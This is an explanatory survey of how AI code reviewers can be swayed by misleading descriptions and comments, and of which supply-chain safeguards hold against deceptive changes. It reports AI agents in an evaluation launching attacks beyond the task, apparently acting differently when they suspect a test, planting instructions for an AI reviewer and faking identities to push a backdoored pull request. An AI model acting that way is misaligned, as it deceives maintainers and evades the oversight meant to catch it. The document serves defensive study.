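Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that later Claude models behaved much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute says it cannot rule out that the later models were cautious because they recognised a test.

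The institute's doubt is based on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later Claude models did so far more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 said it was at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time, also much less often than the later models. Models that suspect such a test generally do not attack, so Opus 5.5's perfect record could reflect better values, better detection of tests, or both.

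The models' stated reasons do not settle this. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A well-aligned model would say this, but a model that knew somebody was checking its alignment could be expected to say it too.

Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, the attack rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's team suggests that growing ability may partly explain the rise. GPT-6 Astra's rate is the hardest to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt, but its actions still broke the limits of the task.

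Anthropic and the institute could both be right, since better training and better recognition of tests may each account for part of the drop. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to vary how strongly a model suspects a test while keeping the task the same, then compare attack rates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post from November, criticizes Anthropic's safety report on the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of this effect. Anthropic did find signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

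## How descriptions and comments sway AI reviewers

In some runs of the July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant instructions for an AI reviewer. But text can also influence an AI reviewer without instructing it. A comment that calls a line safe, or a description that mentions a passed check, might be enough to change the verdict.

Researchers can test whether descriptions and comments sway an AI reviewer by changing only the text around the code. They ask a model whether a function with a known vulnerability is safe, then ask again with different text around the same function. Unlike a person, the model doesn't remember the first reading. If the verdicts differ consistently over hundreds of functions, the text caused the difference.

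### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of vulnerable samples that a model flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe samples that it flags. The safe samples are usually the vulnerable functions after developers fixed them.

Suppose a model reviews 100 vulnerable functions and 100 safe ones. With neutral text, it flags 70 of the vulnerable functions and 50 of the safe ones. With a reassuring description, it flags 50 of the vulnerable functions and 30 of the safe ones. Both rates have fallen by 20 points, so the model is still 20 points more likely to flag a vulnerable function than a safe one. It flags fewer functions overall, but it is no worse at telling safe code from unsafe. If it had flagged 50 of each, it would have lost that ability.

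Either result would help an attacker equally, since 20 more vulnerable functions get past the reviewer. The difference matters to the project because it could correct for a lenient reviewer by acting on weaker suspicions, but that would not help if the reviewer cannot tell vulnerable code from safe code.

### Eight models, three kinds of text

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on eight models. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their fixed versions from PrimeVul, a public collection of real code. They also used 1,242 vulnerable Java samples and 970 vulnerable Python samples. These had no safe counterparts, so the researchers could measure only detection rates on them.

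The researchers varied who had supposedly written the code, how they worded the request for a review, and what an earlier security check had supposedly found. Each kind of text had a reassuring version and an alarming one. They measured the effect as the gap in detection rate between the two versions, divided by the detection rate with neutral text. The effect averaged 33.2% for the wording of the request, 23.5% for the earlier check and 18.4% for the author. For a model that detects 60% of flaws with neutral text, an effect of 23.5% is a gap of about 14 percentage points. Of the 144 gaps, 133 were statistically significant.

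The largest of these effects comes from the wording of the request, but it is the least relevant to misleading descriptions because the project running the reviewer normally writes the request. But a description can easily mention an author's experience or an earlier check. The table gives the results for C and C++ when the text stated that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe.

| Model | Detection, neutral text | False alarms, neutral text | Detection, "safe" result | False alarms, "safe" result |
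|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 91% | 91% | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 86% | 90% | 89% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52% | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39% | 38% | 21% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 28% | 20% | 18% |

Like the invented model above, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 12 points on both its detection rate and its false alarm rate. Across all the models and kinds of text, the false alarm rate changed by almost exactly one point for every point of change in detection. Shahriar and colleagues compare the text to a volume knob because it makes a model more or less likely to flag code without improving its judgement.

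However, the models were poor at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones even with neutral text. The best model was only about 12 points more likely to flag a vulnerable function than a fixed one, and for LLaMA 4, Mistral and Qwen the difference was close to zero. When a model is nearly guessing, the rates at which it flags vulnerable and fixed functions have to rise and fall together. These results therefore can't show whether reassuring text would impair a good reviewer's ability to tell the two apart.

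The detection rates also include cases where the model flagged vulnerable code for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only after reading that a senior security engineer had written them. It named the real flaw in two, was partly right about another two, and was clearly wrong about five. A maintainer who looked into one of the wrong explanations would find nothing and might then merge the change.

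A near-zero difference in detection rates can hide changes in individual verdicts. Claude's detection rate differed by less than one point depending on whether the author was a senior engineer or a new recruit. But it flagged 12 flaws only when the author was a new recruit, and 15 others only when the author was a senior engineer. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

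The AI reviewers' verdicts generally shifted more for flaws that a reviewer must reason about, such as a possible division by zero, than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Human reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment also had more trouble with flaws that lacked such a pattern.

### Why false assurances work better than false alarms

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied claims of a kind that a model could check against the code it is given. They cite the eight-model study by Shahriar and colleagues and used functions from the same collection, but ran their own experiments on other models. Their study covers 16,572 reviews, 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, and 11 model configurations from four companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

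Each function came with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao built the analyser themselves so that they would know which notes were true. For some vulnerable functions, they replaced true notes with false assurances that a missing safety check was present. For some fixed functions, they added false alarms that an existing check was missing. They then compared the models' verdicts after reading the false notes with their verdicts after reading true notes about the same operations.

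False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate from 75% to 64%. Four of the seven models tested later had significant losses of 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy on fixed functions for any of the 11 configurations, and deepseek-chat's accuracy on them rose from 67% to 79%.

The models' written answers suggest why. When told that a check was missing, a model typically went to the line in question, found the check and dismissed the note, but when told that a check was present, it more often repeated the claim and moved on. By an automatic count, which probably misses some cases, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

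The reviewer could have disputed more of the false claims. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Part of the difference in the reviews may still arise because false assurances are harder to refute. One line of code is enough to show that a check exists, but showing that it is missing requires reading the whole function.

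On the volume-knob account, text only changes a model's willingness to flag code, so false assurances and false alarms should each pull verdicts towards their own claim by similar amounts. Results from the seven later models only partly fit this account. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", but false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable", the opposite of what the alarms claimed. One model, Kimi K2.6, barely responded to either kind of note, but it flagged most functions regardless.

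A false assurance in a pull request might have less effect than these. Liu and Gao's instructions described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, which gave the models a reason to rely on it. A model might give less weight to a claim by the person or agent who wrote the change.

Liu and Gao also looked for ways to make models check assurances. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised detection by 18 points on the functions used to develop the idea, but by only about 8 on new ones, a gain that could have been chance. A more reliable method was to check the claims in a separate request, then show the reviewer which ones the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for Alibaba's qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, was not statistically significant.

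### A study in which comments made little difference

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading code comments had no significant overall effect on whether AI reviewers detected vulnerabilities. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, each with one known vulnerability. Eight models reviewed every program both without comments and with comments that falsely played down the flaw, for example by claiming that a security team had approved the code.

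Without comments, the five commercial models found between 89% and 96% of the flaws, and the three open models found between 53% and 72%. Misleading comments changed these rates by between -4 and +5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, which Thornton tried on 30 of the programs, were no better at hiding flaws. They seemed to improve detection at first because those 30 programs were easier than the rest.

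These results appear to contradict the other two studies. Different models can't fully explain this, because Thornton's study and the one by Shahriar and colleagues both included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.3. Programming language doesn't explain it either, since Shahriar and colleagues found effects in Python and Java as well as in C and C++.

The studies conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Shahriar and colleagues' headline figures compare reassuring text with alarming text, whereas Thornton compares misleading comments with no comments. The earlier study's closest match to Thornton's comparison is between neutral text and text claiming a "safe" result. The table shows the change in detection rate, in percentage points, for the three models that both studies tested.

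| Model | Thornton, misleading comments | Shahriar, "safe" result, Python | Shahriar, "safe" result, Java | Shahriar, "safe" result, C/C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | −1 | −10 | −11 | −24 |

On this comparison, the studies nearly agree about GPT-5.2 and are fairly close on Gemini. They disagree about LLaMA 3.3, but Thornton's sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real. With the comments, LLaMA 3.3 missed 12 flaws that it had found without them, and found 11 that it had missed. By a rough calculation from those counts, the true loss could be as much as about 10 points, close to the losses in Python and Java.

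The task probably explains much of the remaining difference. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, with one flaw each, and the commercial models found nearly all the flaws. Text can do little to change a verdict when the flaw is that obvious. The functions in PrimeVul come from real projects, and models struggle to tell the vulnerable ones from the fixed ones. But an easy task can't explain why Thornton's comments had little effect on the open models, since those models missed between 28% and 47% of the flaws even without comments.

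The studies also required different kinds of answers. Shahriar and colleagues asked models for a verdict of safe or vulnerable. Thornton asked models to list vulnerabilities, and counted a flaw as found if the answer contained an expected keyword. A model that has to list problems may search more thoroughly than one that can answer "safe". Thornton did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear whether the comments made models more or less likely to flag code in general.

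None of these studies tested the same sentence as a code comment and as a pull request description on the same functions. Thornton's result is good evidence that crude false comments rarely hide obvious flaws from strong models, but it is much weaker evidence about subtle flaws or text outside the code.

### What an AI reviewer loses without the description

A project could withhold text that might mislead a reviewer. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that persuasive descriptions could change AI reviewers' verdicts, and that withholding the text largely restored detection.

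Telling the model to ignore the text is easier, but less reliable. Shahriar and colleagues strongly warned models that a change's author might have written misleading text about it. Even with the warning, each of the five open models withdrew at least 39% of its correct detections when misleading text accompanied the code. The warning helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini considerably, reducing the share of correct detections they withdrew to 9% and 6%, but Claude did slightly worse with it. Thornton had more success with a similar warning about comments. With it, the number of flaws that five commercial models missed only because of the comments fell from 14 to 4.

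Withholding the description keeps it from misleading the reviewer, but it can also hide flaws that depend on the purpose of the change. For example, a reviewer can't tell whether a program should accept a negative amount without knowing what the amount represents. If a change described as "Update tests" edits the build file to use a newer date library, a reviewer that never sees the description can't notice the mismatch, and the change looks like an ordinary update.

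The experiments give only a rough idea of how much removing assurances and comments harms detection. When Liu and Gao removed all the analyser's assurances, including the true ones, deepseek-chat's detection rate fell by 10 percentage points on vulnerable functions whose notes had been accurate. Thornton reports that removing comments hurt weaker models by taking away useful context, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%, but the comments removed were the misleading ones, and the same four-point difference was not significant in Thornton's own test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better without the comments.

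Shahriar and colleagues suggest withholding the description and commit message while a model reviews the code for security, then using them to check whether the code does what its author intended. They did not test this. Author names and branch names are easier to withhold because they contain little information about the code, but they also had the weakest effect on most of the models.

Having a model review the code before it reads the accompanying text may matter less than preventing that text from overturning an earlier concern. Liu and Gao had a model review the code first and then reconsider with the notes in view, which did little against false assurances. Thornton instead ran one review with comments and one without, and counted a flaw as found if either review caught it. Detection rose for all four models. Some increase was likely anyway, because two reviews catch more flaws than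 one, and the test didn't count the extra false alarms. But with this method, a misleading comment can't cancel a warning from the review without comments.

### Agents that check less in a team

Adding more AI reviewers may help little if they all rely on the same false description. If three reviewers each miss 40% of flaws independently, all three will miss only about 6%. With a shared false description, they may miss the same flaws, and the combined rate could stay near 40%. Each may also check less because the others are there.

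*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem among agents that write software. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs low, which was impossible.

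The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for programs the model built alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, so more capable models did not always do worse in teams.

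In the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, so they noticed harmful results less often. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Each programmer agent tended to stay within its own part of the work. This is reasonable for an agent that follows instructions, but it can leave nobody checking the whole program.

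Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the news task. The agents were balancing safety against cost, not looking for vulnerabilities, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The results therefore don't show how many backdoors a team of AI reviewers would miss.

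Adding more reviewers may not lead to more checking. The researchers tried giving every programmer its own reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The written requirements alone did not lead to more testing, but they seem to have made the programmers more cautious within their own parts, so the finished program caught more cases at a higher cost.

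## Which safeguards hold when the description is false

Some safeguards compare the description of a change with its code, so they can catch a false description only if the two visibly disagree. Others ignore the description and check the code itself, who approved it, or where a release came from. Most wrong descriptions are honest mistakes, and comparing the description with the code is a reasonable way to find them. A project that also needs to guard against deliberate deception has to rely more on safeguards that ignore the description.

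### Comparing the description with the code

*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) applied an early version of this check to phone apps. The same behaviour can be normal in one app and alarming in another. For example, a navigation app needs the user's location, but a wallpaper app does not. The paper's program, CHABADA, sorted 22,521 Android apps into 32 groups by the topics in their descriptions. It then identified the sensitive phone functions each app's code used, such as sending text messages, and ranked the apps in each group by how unusual that use was.

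One of the outliers was a guide to restaurants and pubs in London. Its description placed it among navigation and travel apps, but it sent the device identifier and phone number to an advertising service that the description did not mention. In a separate test, CHABADA flagged 56% of the malicious apps without having learned from any examples of malware. Gorla (2015) put the figure at over 70% in a talk the following January, *Mining Android Apps for Anomalous Behaviors*.

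The restaurant guide also shows how to evade the method. Gorla and colleagues note that if the app's description had disclosed its advertising, the app would have been grouped with other advertising apps and would not have stood out. CHABADA's standard for normal behaviour depends on the description, so an author can choose a description that makes bad behaviour look normal. Similarly, a code change that edits a build file would look odd under the description "Fix typo" but ordinary under "chore: update dependencies".

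For a code change, the simplest check of this kind is a fresh summary. A tool gives a language model the diff without the author's description, asks what the change does, and shows the answer beside the description. For the pull request called "Update tests", a fresh summary should mention the newer date library, which would reveal the omission. The tool also has to remove code comments from the diff, because they can also contain the author's description of the change. For the binary files in XZ Utils, a fresh summary would probably have matched Jia Tan's message, because the diff showed only that someone had added files to the test directory.

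In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) cleaned a dataset by having Claude Sonnet 4 write a new message for each of 50,000 commits and judge whether it meant the same as the original. The two matched for 32,160 commits, or 64%. The researchers discarded the rest as possible errors and don't report how many of the discarded messages were wrong. Many may have been honest messages that gave a reason the diff doesn't show. A project that compared every commit message with a fresh summary might have to look into about a third of its changes.

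Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models can spot a wrong message when they also see the diff. Claude rewrote accurate messages to make each one wrong in one of seven ways, such as naming the wrong file, leaving out a significant change or giving a false purpose. Six open models judged the 19,967 wrong messages that remained after filtering, along with the 32,160 accurate ones.

| Model | Wrong messages caught | Accurate messages wrongly flagged |
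|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 80% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73% | 11% |
| Qwen3 30B | 63% | 18% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 60% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 12% |

These figures differ from those in the paper's summary, where the models caught 86% of wrong messages on average and passed 64% of accurate ones. The paper's more detailed results show that these two figures are swapped. For example, DeepSeek is reported to have caught 89% of wrong messages overall, but its rates for the seven types of error range from 50% to 84% and average 73% when weighted by the number of messages of each type. On average, the models therefore missed over a third of the wrong messages and raised false alarms on 14% of the accurate ones.

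The six models had the most trouble catching false statements of purpose. On average, they caught 47% of these, compared with 73% of wrong file names and 64% of omissions. One commit removed a debugging line to fix a bug, but the altered message said the removal was meant to improve monitoring. The models accepted this false reason because the message described the removal correctly. An attacker could use the same method, describing an edit accurately but giving a false reason for it.

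Newer models would probably do better than these six, which date from 2025 or earlier. But the test is easier than real use in two ways. First, the researchers kept an accurate message only if it matched a fresh summary, so ordinary honest messages would probably set off more false alarms. Second, the wrong messages accompanied harmless commits, whereas an attacker would write the message and the code to fit each other. Only 176 of the wrong messages were omissions, the type of error closest to an unmentioned backdoor.

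A tool can also check a description by running the code. *CASCADE* (2026) uses automatically generated tests to detect disagreements between code and its documentation. If an agent writes that a function now rejects negative amounts, a generated test can call the function with a negative amount. Running the code gives stronger evidence than comparing wording, but the tests cover only the behaviour that the text mentions. A test derived from "rejects negative amounts" would not reveal an unmentioned second way to log in.

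Checks like these are most useful for removing honest errors. Gong and colleagues recommend building them into coding agents so that the agent corrects a bad description before a reviewer sees it. If there were fewer accidental mismatches, the remaining ones would be stronger evidence of deception. However, a compromised agent could use the same feedback to make a false description more convincing, so the project should keep both the original and corrected descriptions.

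### Looking for unusual commits

In *Anomalicious*, Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tried to find malicious commits by looking at who made them, how large they were and which files they touched, without analysing the message or the meaning of the code. Their tool raises an alert when a commit breaks enough rules, for example by editing build files, being much larger than the author's usual commits, or changing files the author has never touched before.

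The tool found the malicious commit in eight of 15 infected repositories, 13 of which had the same malware. In a separate test on 100 JavaScript projects with no known malicious commits, it flagged under 1% of commits in 56 projects and under 5% in 99. Gonzalez and colleagues got these low alert rates by requiring a commit to break half of the rules, but they lowered this threshold to a third to catch the eight malicious commits.

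The stricter settings would have missed the 2018 attack on event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, because the attacker's commit broke exactly a third of the rules. The looser settings flagged it, along with ten others of the library's 291 commits. Comparing the commit message, "add flat map", with the diff would have revealed nothing wrong, because the commit did add a dependency with a similar name. The code to steal Bitcoin wallet keys was in the published package of that dependency.

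All seven missed commits came from contributors the tool rated as trusted. It would probably have given Jia Tan the same rating after two years of regular work. A coding agent would be just as hard to catch this way, since an agent that works all over a project every day rarely departs from its usual behavior.

A maintainer who receives an alert must also judge the intent behind the commit. The tool flagged 34 commits in the web framework Angular.js, most of which changed dependencies, tools or documentation. Gonzalez and colleagues found it very helpful that half of these commits referred to a merged pull request or a reported issue. Such references were reasonable evidence of good intent in 2021, but in July 2026 an agent posted a bug report itself and then planned a pull request to fix the bug.

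### Analysing and running the code

Static analysis searches the code itself for dangerous patterns, such as a program running whatever text a visitor sends, so a false commit message doesn't affect it. It can check every change with little effort, and Wheeler's trial on rigged vote-counting programs suggests that even compiler warnings can expose some deliberate flaws. It often misses flaws that have no recognisable pattern and code hidden in files it can't interpret, like the test files in XZ Utils.

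Many analysers let programmers silence a warning by putting a comment next to the line. If an agent can add such a comment, the result of the check depends on what the agent writes. The "[skip-ci]" tag on the first malicious PHP commit carried a similar risk, because text in the commit message could switch off a check. A project can avoid this by requiring approval for such comments and ignoring skip tags on code changes.

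Tests check only the behavior that somebody thought to test. They are weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code also wrote or edited the tests, so a project should run its existing tests from the main branch as well as the agent's versions. *VeeReview* (2026) studies how often agents' pull requests include tests that match the code they change. It cautions that a pull request without tests may still have been tested elsewhere. Ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger a backdoor that activates only on a secret word or a certain date.

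Isolated execution means running the changed program in a container or virtual machine with no real passwords, and recording which files it opens and which computers it contacts. A false description in a pull request can't hide a connection to an unknown server. But this detects malicious code only if it runs during the test. The script in XZ Utils appears to have injected the backdoor only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package on a common type of Linux system, so other test builds would have seemed clean. The PHP backdoor did nothing until it received a request containing a particular word.

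### Approval by a second person

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software from tampering. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added rules on how projects write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). These rules have four levels, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of the code.

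SLSA's *Source* sets several conditions that make this approval harder to evade:

- The system must show reviewers a readable diff of every text change, and should help them interpret other files, such as images and binaries.
- Approval applies to the final version, so reviewers have to look again if the author edits the change.
- Approval for one repository or branch does not carry over to another.

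These conditions direct reviewers to the change itself, so they would still apply if the author had written no description. But a reviewer who reads only the title and clicks "approve" still satisfies the rule. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and those approvals would look the same as careful ones in SLSA's records.

SLSA's guidelines define a "trusted person" as a human, so neither Copilot nor Claude would count as one of the two people SLSA requires. Their approvals can count toward GitHub's own rule if administrators turn on the preview features that let them approve changes. An agent that submits a change under its own account wouldn't count either, so two people would normally have to review the change. If a developer submits the agent's code under a personal account, that developer may count as one of the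 two, and only one other person has to review it.

SLSA also allows an exception for "trusted robots", automated accounts that may merge certain changes without two human approvals. One of its examples is Dependabot, which updates dependencies. No single person should be able to influence such a robot's identity or code. It isn't clear that a coding agent could meet this condition, because a stranger may be able to change its behaviour by hiding instructions in a bug report, without touching its code. An early version of SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* required two people to review even robots' changes.

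That early version also covers an attacker who proposes a change from one account and approves it from another. It advises projects to match every trusted account to a different real person. The agent in the July 2026 test created false identities to support its own pull request, but their endorsements carried no authority. The danger is greater if maintainers give a helpful stranger that authority. After the XZ attack, the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation jointly warned maintainers about friendly strangers who keep pressing to become maintainers.

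Administrators can undermine these rules if they can switch them off. SLSA gives the example of an administrator who removes a review requirement, pushes a change and then restores the requirement. An organisation can instead set the rule above the project level, so that no single project's administrator can suspend it. A small volunteer project may have no level above it.

Approval is weakest when the attacker is one of the trusted people. SLSA's draft list of threats includes a producer who knowingly submits bad code while following every procedure. The "Mitigation" entry contains only "TODO", and the draft suggests adding the XZ attack as another case. In XZ Utils, a two-person rule would have left Lasse Collin as the only honest reviewer, and he had probably already overlooked the stray full stop.

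### Limiting what an agent can do

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do, even if its description is false and no one finds the malicious code. For example, a project can let an agent propose changes but not merge them, publish releases or read passwords. It can also stop the agent from editing the build process, the tests required for a merge, or the rules for reviewing its changes unless a person approves.

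Permissions are also the main protection while the agent is still working and there is no diff to review. Running the agent in an isolated environment with temporary, narrow credentials limits what a poisoned agent can steal.

AISI drew a similar lesson from the July 2026 incident, in which its agents had open internet access. The institute now plans to allow only the connections each test needs, require a reason for any internet access, and add monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also says that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

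A coding agent often needs the same site for legitimate work that it could use for an attack. Blocking GitHub entirely, for example, would stop it from submitting its changes. A more practical rule would let it read public projects but write only to the one it is working on. This would reduce the damage it could do, but its changes would still need review because it could put a backdoor in that project's next pull request.

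AISI mostly gave other organisations general security advice, such as taking care with outside code and requiring suppliers to meet Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security standard. These measures would help against many attacks, but they don't cover how a maintainer should treat an agent's description.

### Tracing a release to its source

Reviewing source code protects users only if the released program was built from that code. To show that it was, a trusted build service can fetch the source from the official repository, build the program, and sign a record called provenance. The record lists the repository, the version, the build instructions and a hash of the finished file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Before accepting the release, a distributor's software checks the signature, confirms that the file matches the hash, and checks that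 the source and build instructions are the expected ones.

SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes cases where this check rejects a release because it was built from an unofficial copy of the project, built from an unreviewed branch, or altered after it was built. The release's description does not affect the result.

Jia Tan built and signed the altered XZ Utils archives, as Malka explains in an article about how the Linux distribution NixOS could have detected the backdoor. The signature confirmed who had made the archives, but not that they matched the repository. If distributions had required provenance from a trusted build service, Jia Tan could not have hidden the trigger in an archive this way. Putting it in the repository instead would have created a diff, which somebody might have read.

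With reproducible builds, two or more parties build the same source separately and check that the results are bit-for-bit identical. This can expose a compromised build machine. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers tampered with the build system so that it added malicious code to each build. A clean machine building the same source would have produced a different file. However, if the source itself is malicious, every party will build the same backdoor and the results will match.

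That would have happened in XZ Utils if both parties had started from Jia Tan's archive. To find the trigger, they would have had to compare the archive with the repository, or compare the programs built from each. The comparison is easier if the project publishes the exact steps for making the archive's generated files, because anyone can then recreate the archive and spot unexplained differences.

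None of this helps if the malicious code is already in the official source. A release containing the PHP backdoor could have had perfect provenance. According to the SLSA specification, the framework does not show whether developers wrote secure code, and a program's rating does not cover its dependencies. The specification suggests that checking dependencies separately would have prevented the event-stream attack, because the malicious package did not match its public source.

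SLSA's source levels 2 and above also require projects to preserve their history, which in Git means blocking force-pushes. That rule would have stopped the ForceMemo attackers from replacing a project's latest commit, unless the stolen account had permission to switch it off.

### How the safeguards apply to three attacks

The table applies each safeguard to the XZ Utils backdoor, the PHP attack of 2021 and the malicious pull request of July 2026, assuming that the project was using the safeguard properly at the time. Except where a safeguard worked in practice, the entries are judgements based on the published accounts.

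| Safeguard | XZ Utils, 2024 | PHP, 2021 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing description and diff | Would not: the message about test files was accurate | Would have caught it: the first commit added far more than a typo fix | Unknown: the agent planned a plausible fix with code hidden in it |
| Static analysis | Would not: most of the code was in disguised binary files | Unknown: it depends on the analyser's rules | Unknown: the published accounts do not give enough detail about the code |
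| The project's tests | Would not: they treated the files as ordinary samples | Would not: ordinary tests would not send the secret word | Unknown |
| Isolated execution | Unknown: the backdoor needed particular conditions, though it did slow logins | Would not, without the secret word | Unknown for the pull request, though other code from the agent exposed itself in a container |
| Second human approver | Unknown for the test files; would not have caught the trigger, which was outside the repository | Would have caught it: contributors recognised the backdoor once they read it | Caught it: the maintainer refused the change |
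| Limited permissions | Unknown: Jia Tan would have needed help if one person could not both merge and release | Unknown: it depends on which accounts the attacker controlled | Would have prevented it, if the agent could not post to outside projects |
| Provenance | Would have caught the altered archive | Would not: the code was in the official source | Would not: the code would have been in the official source |
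| Reproducible builds | Would not, if everyone used the same archive | Would not | Would not |
| Comparing archive and source | Would have caught the trigger | Would not | Would not |
| Monitoring after release | Caught it, nearly five weeks after the first bad release | Unknown: the code never reached a release | Unknown: the project never accepted the code |

No safeguard in the table would definitely have stopped all three attacks. Provenance and the archive comparison do well against the XZ Utils backdoor because Jia Tan put a necessary part of it outside the reviewed source. They would not have detected it if Jia Tan had hidden all of it in the repository. A second approver looks best against the PHP attack and the July pull request, where the attackers had not become trusted maintainers and people could recognise the malicious code by reading it.

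Monitoring after release can catch code that passed every earlier check, but by then users have already installed it. The value of monitoring therefore depends on how quickly they can go back to a safe version. Linux distributions went back to safe versions of XZ soon after Andres Freund disclosed the backdoor in it.

### Why two checks can be little better than one

A project will usually combine several of these safeguards. How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first one. Suppose 100 changes contain hidden malicious code and two checks each miss 30 of them. If the checks fail independently, the second misses 30% of the 30 that got past the first:

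0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

Nine of the 100 malicious changes get through. But if both checks rely on the same false description, they could miss exactly the same changes, in which case the second check catches none of the 30 that the first missed. If the second check misses 60% of those 30, 18 get through.

The upper limit of 30 assumes that the project measured each check's miss rate on changes with false descriptions. If the project used honest or neutral descriptions, a false description might raise each check's miss rate to 40%, and up to 40 of the changes could get through.

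Two AI models are not independent in this sense if both read the author's description first. A person who reads only an AI tool's summary inherits that tool's mistakes. A better pair is a person who reads the diff and an isolated run of the program, because a misleading comment can't change what the program does and a delayed trigger doesn't stop a person from noticing odd code. Their combined miss rate could be below 9% if each is good at catching what the other misses. To find out, a project that plants test flaws should record which flaws each check misses, as well as how many.

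Extra checks also add false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 10% of honest changes, and either one can hold up a merge, together they will stop 19% of honest changes. Requiring both to agree reduces the number of alarms but lets more bad changes through. When Gong and colleagues required their mismatch score and an embedding method to agree, precision rose only from 0.742 with the score alone to 0.760, while recall fell from 0.548 to 0.452.

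### What volunteers can afford

Running a model on a short diff costs very little, but someone has to spend time deciding whether each flag points to a real problem. Suppose a project receives 1,000 pull requests and 20 have clearly wrong descriptions. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured for gpt-oss-20B, the model would correctly flag 16 of these and wrongly flag about 106 others. At ten minutes each, the 122 flags would take about 20 hours to investigate, and most or all of the 16 real mismatches would be honest mistakes.

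A company can assign someone to investigate flagged descriptions, but a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings will probably start ignoring the warnings. Sending a flagged description back to its author for correction takes the maintainer less work, though a deceptive author would write a more convincing one. The project could reserve human investigation for changes to sensitive parts, such as logins, permissions, the build process and binary files. Ogenrwot and Businge also suggest using the number of commits and files in an agent's pull request as early signs of its scope, because a line count can miss wide-ranging changes.

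Some safeguards need effort mainly during setup. A maintainer can block force-pushes, cancel approvals after an edit and deny agents the right to merge, without having to judge an alarm on each change. Building releases automatically from the repository takes longer to set up but also saves the work of building them by hand.

Two human approvals for every change take far more work, and a project with one maintainer can't provide them. According to SLSA, its higher levels take more effort, and projects can adopt them gradually. A small project might ask for a second reviewer, if it can find one, only when a change affects a sensitive file. Linux distributions and companies that use the software could supply some of those reviewers. They could also compare archives with source code, so that one comparison protects many users without adding to the maintainer's work.
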